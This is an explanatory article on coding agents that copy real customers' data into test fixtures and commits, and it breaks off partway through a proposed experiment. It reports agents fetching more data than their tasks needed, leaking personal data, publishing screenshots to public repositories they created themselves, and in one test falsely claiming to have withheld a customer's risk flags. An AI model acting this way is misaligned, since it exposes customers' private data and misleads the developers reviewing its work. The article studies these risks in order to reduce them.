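# Real customer and user records in test fixtures and reproduction cases written by coding agents

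## How does a real customer's record end up in a test file?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little supervision. Companies use these agents to fix bugs in software that already has customers, and a bug report often starts with one customer's problem. To investigate, the agent may look up that customer's data. Sometimes it then saves that data in a test file, and the customer's name, address or bank details become part of the company's code. These details are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

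Production is the live system that real customers use, including its database and logs. Developers keep the code separately in a repository, a folder with a history of every change. They add to that history with commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version of the code. Colleagues can read the changes line by line, in a view called a diff, before they accept or reject it.

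Most repositories also contain tests, small programs that run part of the software on known input and check the result. That input often comes from a fixture, a file or code block of fixed data that the test loads. (The manual for pytest, a Python testing tool, uses the word more broadly for anything that gives tests a "fixed baseline", including the function that prepares the data.) *How to provide initial data for models*, a manual page for the web framework Django, has an example in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, that contains the first and last names of two people, John Lennon and Paul McCartney. A seed file is a similar script or data file that fills an empty development or test database.

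A reproduction case is the input and steps that make a reported bug happen again. Developers often turn it into a regression test, which they keep in the repository to check that the fixed bug has not returned. This matters for privacy because any customer data in the input, even if it was needed only for an afternoon, stays in the repository as long as the test does.

### From bug report to pull request

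*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model its task. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a command to open a file or search the code. The harness runs the call (some settings require the user's permission first), adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This continues until the model reports that it has finished. Anything a tool returns, whether a source file or a database row, becomes part of the text the model receives.

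Coding agents follow a fairly regular process when they fix bugs. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, traced five agents through 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. Three activities were central: finding the code responsible, writing a patch, and writing a test that reproduces the bug. The order varied between agents. MASAI wrote its test early, while SWE-Agent and OpenHands wrote theirs after the patch. A patch counts as good if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and the tests that passed before still pass.

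The instructions for such a test can be quite specific. The prompt printed in *DPIAgent* (2026) requires the test to fail because of the reported bug, not because of, say, a missing import, and to match the style and conventions of the existing tests. The prompt for a commercial product can be much shorter. In an example from *Claude Code*, Anthropic's help page for its coding agent of that name, the developer asks for the top-priority issue and then types "go ahead and fix it". The agent reads the ticket, finds the code, proposes a fix, runs the tests and leaves a diff for the developer. Robbes and colleagues note that some agents also make the commit or open the pull request.

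### The invoice export

In an invented example, a company lets its customers choose the format in which they download their invoices. Most choose a spreadsheet. A few have old accounting software that needs a fixed-width file, in which every field takes up a set number of bytes. These customers have the value "fixed" in the export_format column of the customer table. One of them complains that the download never works, and a support worker writes in a ticket that the invoice export crashes for customer 48213 and that nobody else has reported it.

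1. A developer passes the ticket to a coding agent. The agent can reach the production database through an MCP server, a connector, built to the Model Context Protocol, that gives an agent access to a tool such as a database or error tracker.
2. The agent queries production for everything in the row of customer 48213 and receives 24 columns.
3. It saves the row as a JSON fixture, customer_48213.json.
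4. It writes a test that loads the fixture and runs the export. The test fails with a text-decoding error, and the error message points to the line that shortens surnames.
5. It corrects that line.
6. It runs the test again, and this time the test passes. So do all the older tests.
7. It commits the correction and, with it, both new files: the test and the fixture.

The faulty line, in Python, is this:

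`surname.encode("utf-8")[:20].decode("utf-8")`

The fixed-width export turns the surname into bytes, keeps the first 20 and turns those back into text. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and an accented one such as ó or ñ takes two. The customer's surname is Villavicencio-Ordóñez. The part up to the "d" fills 17 bytes, ó fills bytes 18 and 19, and ñ fills bytes 20 and 21. The cut keeps only half of the ñ, which is not valid text, so the program crashes. The bug doesn't affect surnames of 20 bytes or fewer, or longer ones in which a character ends at byte 20. It doesn't affect other export formats either, because they don't shorten names. The corrected line drops an incomplete last character.

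So the crash depends on two columns out of 24. The agent had two good opportunities to get rid of the others.

| Step at which the agent could have dropped them | Columns | Why the test does not need them |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, the query | customer_id, date_of_birth, email, phone, tax_id, iban, card_last4, plan, credit_limit, balance_due, language, marketing_consent, support_notes, created_at, last_login_ip (15 columns) | The export code never reads them |
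| Step 4, once the failing test had pointed to the surname line | account_number, title, first_name, street_address, city, postcode, country (7 columns) | The export prints them, but blanks would do |
| None | surname, export_format (2 columns) | Together they cause the crash |

The commit at step 7 was the last chance to remove anything before it entered the repository's history. Even the customer's surname could be replaced with any other that has a two-byte character in the right place.

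Some of the 22 unneeded columns are worse to leak than others. The email address, account number and bank account number (iban) are direct identifiers, values that each point to one person. Date of birth and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination with other values. The support_notes column is free text and could contain anything a support worker recorded, such as a death in the family that explains a late payment. The test passes with 24 columns just as it would with two, so the agent gets no error or warning.

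### Other routes into the repository

A direct query is only one way for a record to get into a test file. The others are:

- Support exports. A support worker attaches a customer's order history to a ticket as a spreadsheet, and the agent copies the file, or a few rows of it, into the fixtures folder. The software consultancy behind Modus Create's *Privacy Considerations for Agentic Coding* forbids its developers to store such exports in the codebase at all, and lists spreadsheets, PDF reports and logs with user identifiers as examples.
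- Log lines and error-tracker events. An error tracker is a service that collects crash reports from production. Sentry, which runs one, has a guide in which the developer asks the agent to list the worst recent errors and the users affected, then to fetch the latest event with the log output around it, and then to fix the code. The fetched data becomes part of the agent's conversation. An email address in a log line is then one copy away from a test.
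- Recorded API responses, or "cassettes". Some testing tools record a real exchange with an outside service, for example a payment provider, and replay the recording in later test runs. If the first exchange involved a live account, the recording contains that customer's details.
- Snapshot tests. These save the whole output of a piece of code and compare later outputs with it. When the input was a real customer's invoice, the saved output has the name and address in it, even if the test code itself contains neither.
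- Database dumps turned into seed files. For someone who already has data, the Django manual calls its export command the "most straightforward way" of making a fixture. The command works the same on a database full of customers.

Scripts that repair data can also contain a person's details. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a script in a project's repository that corrected a birthday feature for one user, identified by username. The script was discovered when it failed in the automated tests, which started from an empty database where that user did not exist.

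### What agents change

Human developers put real customer records in test files long before coding agents existed. In *We kept seeing leaked PII into test data*, Kitchell admits that the author's team committed real users' email addresses to test fixtures more than once, despite reminders and manual review. The post advertises a scanner the team built for the problem, but that hardly makes the admission less believable. *AI strategy blind spot*, by Singh and Bidasaria, explains that developers ordinarily do this because they need realistic data quickly, and a copy of production is the fastest option and usually the easiest. A copy may also already exist. In an informal reader poll by Ozar, a database consultant, developers saw unaltered production data about two thirds of the time.

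Agents first change how developers get access to customer data. In many companies a developer who wanted this data had to ask a database administrator, who might provide a masked copy, with the identifying values replaced or altered. Redgate, which sells database tools, argues that an agent skips the administrator and works with whatever database it can reach. Redgate has an interest in the argument because it sells masking software, but Anthropic's connection guide for Claude Code supports it to some extent. The guide includes a request for the email addresses of ten random users as an example prompt, and its sample database connection has "prod" in the address. The account in that sample is read-only, which protects the database from damage but doesn't prevent copying. Modus Create bans connections to live production databases outright.

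Speed also matters, because an agent can copy a customer's row into the invoice fixture in seconds without any person having looked at the values. A developer who builds the fixture by hand has to open the row and paste it, and will probably notice a date of birth or a bank account number.

The volume of code that agents write is another factor. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them by February 2026. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. By November, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* reported signs of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits went from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

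It is harder to establish whether people read less of what agents write. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public repositories. They found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human participation in only 16%. But in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, the share with visible human participation was 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the people's. Maintainers can also read and approve a change without leaving a comment, which would not appear in the data. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. On this evidence, reviewers do not neglect agents' work in particular, but they have more to review, so each line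 is likely to get less attention. Company repositories, where most customer records would turn up, are largely private and may be different.

Developers' accounts fit that reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 56% said they inspected diffs, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 48% of developers said they always verify AI-written code before committing it.

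A diff would not show the query at step 2. A developer can stop the query only when the agent asks for permission, and Wu and colleagues found that people often approve such requests without looking closely. They asked about seven types of action, including access to personal, customer or other protected data. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type without a close look. Those who inspected diffs were more careful about access to customer data in particular.

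Many developers turn off permission requests altogether, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. A person then first sees the agent's work in the pull request. OWASP warns that reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss the other files, which it calls the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. In the invoice case, the requested change is one line of the export code, and the customer's record is in a separate file that a reviewer can approve without opening.

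## Why does a coding agent use a real record when an invented one would do?

The test in the invoice example needed one long surname with a two-byte character in the right place, and the agent could have made one up. It may have saved the customer's row instead because the row already worked as a test and the agent had fetched all of it. The project's instructions may also have discouraged fake data, or the repository may have contained similar files. Researchers have directly measured agents fetching more data than they need, though not in programming tasks. The evidence for the other causes is indirect, and it is unclear how much each one contributes.

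### The real row already makes the test fail

An agent must know which part of a customer's data triggers the bug before it can replace that data. Until the agent in the example traced the crash to the surname line, customer 48213's row was the only input it knew would fail.

An ordinary invented customer would not have triggered the bug. The surname García-López, for example, is too short, and a 30-letter English surname has no accented letter for the export to cut in half. An invented surname of 19 unaccented letters followed by ñ would trigger it, but the agent can work that out only once it understands the bug.

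Ceka and colleagues describe a standard under which a test must fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. The standard doesn't restrict where the input comes from. A test that uses the real row meets it immediately, while one that uses an invented row takes at least one more round of editing and running. Developers often ask for the test first, when the agent may not yet know why the input fails, and this makes a suitable row harder to invent. A sample instruction file from Real Python, a tutorial site, contains the rule "Always write tests first when implementing features or fixing bugs".

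The agent could still replace the row after fixing the bug, but by then every test passes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' working loop, which responds to failures. A fixture with 22 unnecessary columns doesn't cause a failure, so an agent would probably leave it alone too. This is an inference, since the experiment was about outdated tests, not personal data.

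### Agents fetch more than the task needs

The agent could save the whole row only because it had asked for all of it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make requests like this, using 1,182 cases in 16 areas, including healthcare, finance and customer support. In each case the agent works as an assistant and receives an ordinary request. It has eight tools for reading records, inspecting files and sending or saving results, and at most six steps to use them. The records are invented, but the tool calls really run. Nobody tries to trick the agent, and no tool contains hidden instructions.

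Before testing any model, the researchers set a minimum scope for each task, covering the sources, fields, time period, file format and confidentiality limits it required. An item was in scope only if the agent needed it to complete the task correctly. Information useful only as confirmation or context was out of scope. A task could have several minimal routes, and the researchers checked that at least one worked. They then looked for seven ways an agent could exceed the scope.

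| Behaviour | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-filename access | 217 | The agent checks a patient's glucose and medication, and also opens a staff roster in the same folder |
| Sensitive-filename access | 158 | The task is to find a glucose level, and the agent opens a file of passwords and keys |
| Cross-format access | 145 | The user asks for a loan report in Word format, and the agent also opens a spreadsheet of the same name that lists an undisclosed offshore fund |
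| Out-dated data access | 138 | The user asks for today's vital signs, and the agent loads the patient's full history |
| Excess-field access | 218 | The task needs two laboratory values, and the agent requests every field, including the national identity number and home address |
| Forbidden-content access | 163 | The agent opens a judge's notes although the file name and description carry a confidentiality warning |
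| Out-of-scope inferential access | 143 | The task needs a loyalty balance and a delivery status, and the agent retrieves purchases that suggest a pregnancy |

Excess-field access is the closest to step 2 of the invoice example. Here the same tool accepts either a list of named fields or an asterisk, which means all fields. The agent can look up the field names first without seeing any values, and the researchers verified that the narrow request was enough, so an agent that receives the full record has chosen to request it. In a database query, the choice is between `SELECT surname, export_format` and `SELECT *`.

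A case counted as an exposure if any tool result contained an item from a prepared list of out-of-scope details, whether or not the agent mentioned it afterwards. All ten models exposed such data, at rates ranging from 6.77% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to 51.95% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 48.22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.56% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These figures pool all seven behaviours, so they don't measure how often an agent asked for every field.

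Models that completed more tasks also tended to expose more (the Spearman correlation was 0.818, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This may be partly because a model that handles tools badly finishes fewer tasks and retrieves less of everything. But a capable model doesn't have to over-fetch at the highest rate. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.70% versus 86.46%) with well under half the exposure rate.

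Data that an agent has fetched is easy to get out of it. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked it about a sensitive detail. In 45.60% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had fetched out-of-scope data and revealed a protected detail in its reply. It had fetched such data and revealed nothing, either then or in its original answer, in only 4.48% of cases. Models sometimes revealed a detail without any recorded over-fetching, so the answers do not prove where a detail came from. A coding agent writing a fixture is in a similar position, because the customer's row is still in its conversation.

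The researchers tried three additions to the agent's standing instructions, which helped only partly. The mildest told the agent to think about whether the material contained private information before answering. The strongest gave it the role of a privacy-aware assistant, listed protected categories such as health and financial records, and told it to refuse requests to confirm such records for a named person. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the exposure rate fell from 29.44% to 22.93% with the mildest and to 16.75% with the strongest. Across five models, the strongest version lowered the rate by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points, but every model's rate stayed above half its original level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was still 36.47%. All three additions were mainly about disclosure, so an instruction to request only the necessary fields might do better.

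Confidentiality notices inside the data did not reliably help either. The sensitive text included one in 44 cases, and seven of the ten models revealed protected details more often in those cases than in the rest. The comparison is rough because the sample is so small.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to today's coding agents. The newest models in the benchmark, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and developers now have much stronger ones. The benchmark also has no debugging tasks. A request for two laboratory values makes clear which fields the agent needs, whereas a bug report rarely identifies the columns responsible, so an agent investigating an unexplained crash has a fair reason to look beyond the obvious fields. That would not justify querying all 24 columns in the invoice example, because the export code reads only nine of them and the agent could have read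 that code before it queried the table.

Some developers also want agents to explore real data. In a guide to Claude Code, the software company Serokell recommends a read-only database account so that the agent can "inspect real data" and find edge cases before it changes a query. This is useful, but it puts real rows in the agent's conversation before anyone has asked for a test.

### Project instructions that demand real data

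Many repositories contain an instruction file for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of a conversation. Developers use it for commands, style rules and advice on testing. Some also use it to forbid mocks. A mock is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a database or a payment service, and it returns whatever the test's author has set it to return.

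The rules can be very broad. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, quote one from the open-source project browser-use: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" Its only exception is for the language model. The developer NessimBenA, in *Mitigating Claude Code Reward Hacking issues*, published a file with the rule "Never use mock or fabricated data". ericflo (2025), in *NO MOCKS, NO FALLBACKS, FAIL FAST, FAIL LOUD*, wants tests to run against "real databases, real APIs, real services". (Claude Opus wrote that policy, and ericflo endorsed it.)

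Such rules are sound because a test that uses mocks or invented data can pass when the real system would fail. In a personal manual, the developer drsh4dow says that a sign-up test that replaces the database, the login system and the email service with mocks is "testing literally nothing". This test would still pass if the real database rejected every new user. NessimBenA lists a similar problem with Claude Code, which used mock data to get a passing test for something that failed on real data.

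But a ban on mocks is easily confused with a ban on invented data. A test can use a real database in which every customer is fictional. ericflo allows for this by recommending test environments and Docker containers, which can run a disposable database for the tests. A milder instruction file, *my ~/.claude/claude.md*, combines a preference for "testing real behavior" with in-memory or test databases. A rule against fabricated data, by contrast, forbids fictional customers if taken literally, so an agent could use customer 48213's real record but not the invented Ms García-López.

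Other rules in the same file can add to the problem. NessimBenA tells the agent to ask for any missing real inputs and, where appropriate, to show how to obtain them, with database clients as one example. The agent must also commit each file immediately after changing it. In the invoice example, an agent following these rules could commit a customer's row to the repository's history before fixing the bug. However, the file forbids new files that exist only for testing, which would rule out customer_48213.json but not the same values in an existing test.

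A rule that forbids nothing can also be ambiguous. Hora and Robbes report that the smart-home project Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services and "Use fixtures with realistic JSON data". An invented record can be realistic, but an agent that has just seen a real response can comply most easily by copying it.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that agents over-apply rules about tests. A developer named Jesse caught Claude Code deleting tests and asked five parallel sessions the same question about it. Four attributed the deletions to the instructions in the CLAUDE.md file. This evidence is weak because Jesse no longer had the logs and paraphrased the answers from memory, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

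Most instruction files for coding agents probably do not ban mocks. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 CLAUDE.md files on GitHub. About 102,000 of them mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks, including files that encourage their use. Agents do not always follow such bans. In browser-use, the researchers found five agent commits that added mocks, two of which did not seem to fall under the exception in the project's rule.

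### Agents copy what the repository already holds

Coding agents usually read existing code before writing their own, and developers encourage this. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends a separate exploration phase before any planning or coding. Dzombak's *Streamlining my user-level CLAUDE.md* (2025) includes the instruction "Learn from existing implementations". If the fixtures folder in the invoice example had already held customer_31007.json and customer_40552.json, which a developer had copied from production years earlier, the agent would have had a precedent for the new file's name and format, and for copying its contents from production.

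The closest evidence for this comes from security research, and it is only an analogy. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents repeat security flaws they find in a repository. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed, removed the code at each one, and asked an agent to write it again from a short description.

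Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the repository contained the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. The researchers tested the agents' solutions with an input known to trigger the original flaw. Across five agents, the share of working solutions without the flaw averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

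When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their flawed code, the agents said in 76.5% of the explanations that they had followed similarly flawed code elsewhere. When asked to review the same code instead, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance does not seem to have been the main problem. An agent might likewise recognise a customer's row as personal data if asked, and still commit it because the folder is full of files with similar rows.

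Telling the agents to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gap between the two versions for all five. A warning about bugs in existing code and a general reminder about security each narrowed it, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained.

Sun and colleagues also ran 96 tasks in which the existing code belonged to separate applications that the agent did not need to read. The gap between secure and insecure existing code was only 7.8 points in these tasks. An agent writing a fixture normally has to match the format of the existing ones, so the C and C++ tasks are probably the better comparison. The flaws spread mainly to new code where the same kind of flaw was possible. If real records spread in the same way, real customers in the invoice fixtures would affect other customer fixtures but have little influence on, say, a test of date arithmetic.

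The analogy is limited because a missing safety check is part of the code an agent imitates, while a record's format is separate from its values. An agent could copy the layout of customer_31007.json and fill it with an invented person's details. Imitation can also help. In the 96 tasks, secure neighbouring applications raised the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 4.4 points compared with no neighbours. A folder of plainly fictional customers might encourage agents to add more fictional ones.

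### Agents' tests also contain many stand-ins

Copying real data is not always the default. Hora and Robbes examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for test-changing commits without a detectable agent, which are mostly human work. Training may be one reason, since the software developer Willison (2026) notes that the training data contains many good examples of Python tests, including ones that mock outside services.

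The difference is smaller when agents and people work on the same project. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In repositories with 10 to 49, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. Milanese and colleagues studied Java projects and detected no difference in how often new tests created mocks, but their estimate was imprecise.

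These counts show that agents often use stand-ins, but not whether the values inside them came from real people. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names in the code. A variable named mock_customer therefore counts as a mock even if it contains the complete row of customer 48213, and a fixture with entirely invented values doesn't count if it is named customer_a.

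The amount of test code also matters, because each new test may need new input data. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests with agent involvement and 95,759 with no detectable agent, all merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. In a typical repository, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, against 45.8% of human ones of the same size. The odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests. When the researchers pooled all the repositories, the difference almost disappeared (60.1% against 59.4%), mainly because agents were more active in projects that tested less.

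Agent-supported pull requests added new tests about 7 to 10 percentage points more often than human ones, modified existing tests 5 to 8 points less often, and deleted tests 1 to 4 points less often. So agents have more occasions than people to create test data, and they remove existing data less often. The comparison did not cover what the data contained.

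## How often do coding agents publish or commit personal data?

Nobody appears to have published a count of real people's records in test files written by coding agents. The closest evidence is from screenshots that agents put on public GitHub pages, and from laboratory tests in which agents wrote tickets, reports and help pages from confidential records. Agents often disclosed more than they should have, but we can't infer from this how often a case like customer 48213's occurs.

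Public code would be the easiest place to start counting. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. The collection includes the changes to each file for 33,596 of these pull requests, which come from projects with at least 100 stars. Hora and Robbes also released the data from their study of mocks, which covers 48,563 agent commits. A researcher could search the test files in either set of projects for email addresses, telephone numbers and bank account numbers.

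It would be hard to tell which matches belong to real people. An email address in a fixture could be invented, the developer's own or a customer's, and the file may not show which. A real person's details can also come from the model's training data rather than a database. Rates measured in popular open-source projects would also be a poor estimate for companies, because many of those projects have no customer database for an agent to read.

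### PixelLeak

The largest known case of coding agents publishing internal company data involves images. Glow's *PixelLeak*, from September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed in more than 900 GitHub repositories. Typically, a developer had asked an agent to change something on a screen and show reviewers the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so they could not do this. Some agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository, which let reviewers see them but also made them visible to everyone else.

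In one case, a developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to check a repair to a billing screen used inside the company. The agent set up a public repository under the developer's own GitHub username and uploaded screenshots to it, including some of a utility company's billing records. The company's security team did not notice, because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow reported them. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username.

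The practice also spread between agents. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers used a small open-source program called gitshot, which puts screenshots online so that reviewers can see them. An agent had discovered the program by itself at several large organisations. At one software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the method within a week as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. They applied it to every development ticket and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings.

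Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. In this test, the developer had a version of Minesweeper in a private repository and asked the agent to change the colour of the header and show the result. The agent reasoned that "GitHub cannot render images from a private repo in a PR description". For that reason, and to keep everything except the game's single web page out of the private repository, it created a new public repository for the two screenshots. The reasoning that Glow published addresses whether the reviewers would see the images, but not who else would. An agent could similarly put a customer's row in a fixture if it considers only whether the test works and not who will read the file.

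Glow sells security software and has an interest in alarming results. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) points out that Glow did not name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the figures. The figures also don't give a rate, because Glow counted exposed images but not the times agents handled screenshots safely. Many of the images showed unreleased features, and Glow does not say how many contained personal data. Even the billing records may have been about the utility as a business customer rather than individual people.

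PixelLeak resembles the fixture problem in that agents at real companies saved internal data where it did not belong. But the data was in screenshots, and the agents made it public straight away. A fixture would usually go into the company's private repository, where fewer people could see it. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar count for passwords and keys. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 of them in 1,994 public repositories, in commands that Claude Code had saved because developers chose "don't ask again".

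### The Singapore and Korea tests

A laboratory test can provide the denominator that PixelLeak lacks. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, on how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is trying to trick them. The researchers gave three models 12 routine tasks, including staff onboarding, refunds and managing code repositories. They did not name the models, but two were closed and one had downloadable weights.

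Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each model. MCP servers gave the agents access to files, databases, email and, in some tasks, the code-hosting platform GitLab. The researchers did not filter what the tools returned, so an agent that opened a repository could come across files unrelated to its task. A fourth model played the user and scored the results.

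Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, and correctness and safety were scored separately. The correctness criteria covered whether the agent did what the user wanted, and the safety criteria covered whether it handled the data properly, for example whether it left API keys out of its emails. A safety criterion did not count if the agent never reached the step where it could leak something. A run was fully safe only if it met every safety criterion that counted.

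Three of the tasks are particularly relevant here. In the security triage task, the agent looked up vulnerabilities in a database, opened issues about them and wrote a summary report. In the CI/CD task, it moved the configuration for automated testing and release from a private repository to a public template. In the FAQ task, it wrote articles for a public help centre from customer support records, an internal wiki and product information. The Korean institute's runs had these results:

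| Task | What the agent should have left out | Correctness criteria met | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security triage | Server addresses, credentials, details of how to exploit a flaw | 97.1% to 100% | 10% of runs fully safe |
| CI/CD migration | Deployment tokens, access keys, internal server addresses | 100% for two models, 81.4% for the third | 0% to 10% of runs fully safe |
| Public FAQ | Customers' personal data, internal memos, administrators' information | 100% for two models, 83.3% for the third | 58.3%, 96.7% and 59.3% of criteria met |

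In security triage, agents did nearly everything the user asked, but only one run in ten was fully safe. This measure is strict because a single lapse makes the whole run unsafe. On average, the models met between 60.8% and 88.9% of the safety criteria in the first two tasks, so they held back much of the sensitive information. That may not be enough, because even one working deployment token in a public template or one bank account number in a fixture is a serious leak.

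The FAQ task is the closest of the three to writing a fixture, because the agent starts with support records about particular customers and has to produce a document that needs to describe only the general problem. Its safety figures are shares of criteria met, so they are not comparable with the shares of fully safe runs in the other two rows. Of the two models with perfect correctness, one met 58.3% of the safety criteria and the other met 96.7%. The second model's result suggests that an agent can write useful articles without exposing customers.

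Baek and colleagues read a sample of the runs and found that agents generally recognised obviously sensitive items such as passwords. The agents did worse when the context was more nuanced, and in the FAQ task some exposed customer information that they should have anonymised. A surname in a fixture is probably more like that customer information than like a password, because nothing about it marks it as secret.

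The agents' own accounts were not always reliable either. In one refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them and reported that it had withheld them. When an agent states in a pull request that its test data is anonymised, a reviewer should therefore open the file and check.

Results also varied with the test environment. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the strongest model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's. The model and tasks were the same, but the two institutes built their tools separately. A coding agent's leak rate would probably vary between companies for similar reasons.

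None of the 12 tasks asked an agent to reproduce a bug or write a test, and in the two tasks most like a developer's work, the sensitive information was mainly about servers and credentials. The evaluation is good evidence that an agent can complete a task correctly and still handle data carelessly, but weaker evidence of how often agents commit personal data.

### Three other benchmarks

*AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents that operate websites leave out private details that a task does not need. It has 246 tasks on copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab. In one GitLab task, the agent has to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentions a divorce. At least one model leaked something in 29 of the 48 GitLab tasks. When the researchers added a prompt that explained which information was sensitive and showed examples of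 careful reasoning, the number of tasks with a leak fell from 162 to 73 across all the websites, but most of the drop came from Reddit posts. For GitLab it fell only from 29 to 24, and for GitLab comments it rose from 10 to 11 out of 20. The tasks involve text about code, not code itself, and the models date from 2024, so current agents may do better.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 more recent models as assistants with access to a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other personal applications. Twelve leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the 117 scenarios. Among models that completed most tasks, the leak rate in runs where they did not refuse ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three privacy prompts, tried on three models, each cut the average rate by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents also completed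 more tasks. The rates are high partly because the method searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so Goel and Gurevych use them to compare models, not to estimate leaks in real use. They also exclude coding agents from their conclusions, which makes this benchmark the least directly applicable to coding agents of the three.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks where each private detail goes as an agent moves through a series of business tools. Each of its 2,150 cases specifies in advance which tools need which details, and the disclosure rate is the number of unauthorised disclosures divided by the number of opportunities for one. Across nine agents, the rate was 51.43% for tickets, the worst destination, and 21.63% in the coding cases. More than 80% of the non-empty description fields contained at least one detail that the receiving tool did not need. The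 benchmark follows data into business tools, so the coding figure is not a rate for commits. The ticket result is still relevant because a coding agent often starts from a ticket, and a ticket written by another agent may already contain customer details that the bug report did not need.

### Leaks before coding agents

Patient records reached GitHub well before coding agents were common. In August 2020 the Dutch security researcher Jelle Ursem and the news site DataBreaches.net published *No Need to Hack When It's Leaking*, a report on nine leaks from American health-care organisations and their suppliers, which they estimated had exposed the data of 150,000 to 200,000 patients. A common cause was that developers had written login details into code in public repositories, where anyone could find them and use them to reach the patient data. Ursem searched specifically for leaks, so his findings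 don't show how common they were among health-care organisations.

Surveys cover more organisations but usually concern test environments, not repositories. In a 2024 survey by Perforce, which sells the masking product Delphix, 54% of organisations reported a breach or theft of sensitive data from systems outside production, such as those for development and testing, and 86% said they allowed exceptions to their data compliance rules in such systems. Perforce benefits from high figures, but Ozar's informal poll also suggests that developers often see unaltered production data. Developers can copy real data from a test database into a fixture, but the surveys did not measure how often they do.

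This history makes it harder to tell whether an agent was responsible for a record found in a repository today. A person may have put a customer's row in an old fixture, and an agent may have later copied it into a new file. A fair measurement would have to compare agents with human developers on the same tasks.

### An experiment that would give a rate

Researchers could measure the rate directly by giving coding agents a production database full of invented customers and checking which of those customers end up in commits. The invented details would act as planted identifiers. The experiment would have five steps:

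1. Build the database and give each customer values that exist nowhere else, such as an email address at a domain the researchers own, an unusual surname and a distinctive sentence in the support notes. If one of these values appears in a commit, it almost certainly came from the database.
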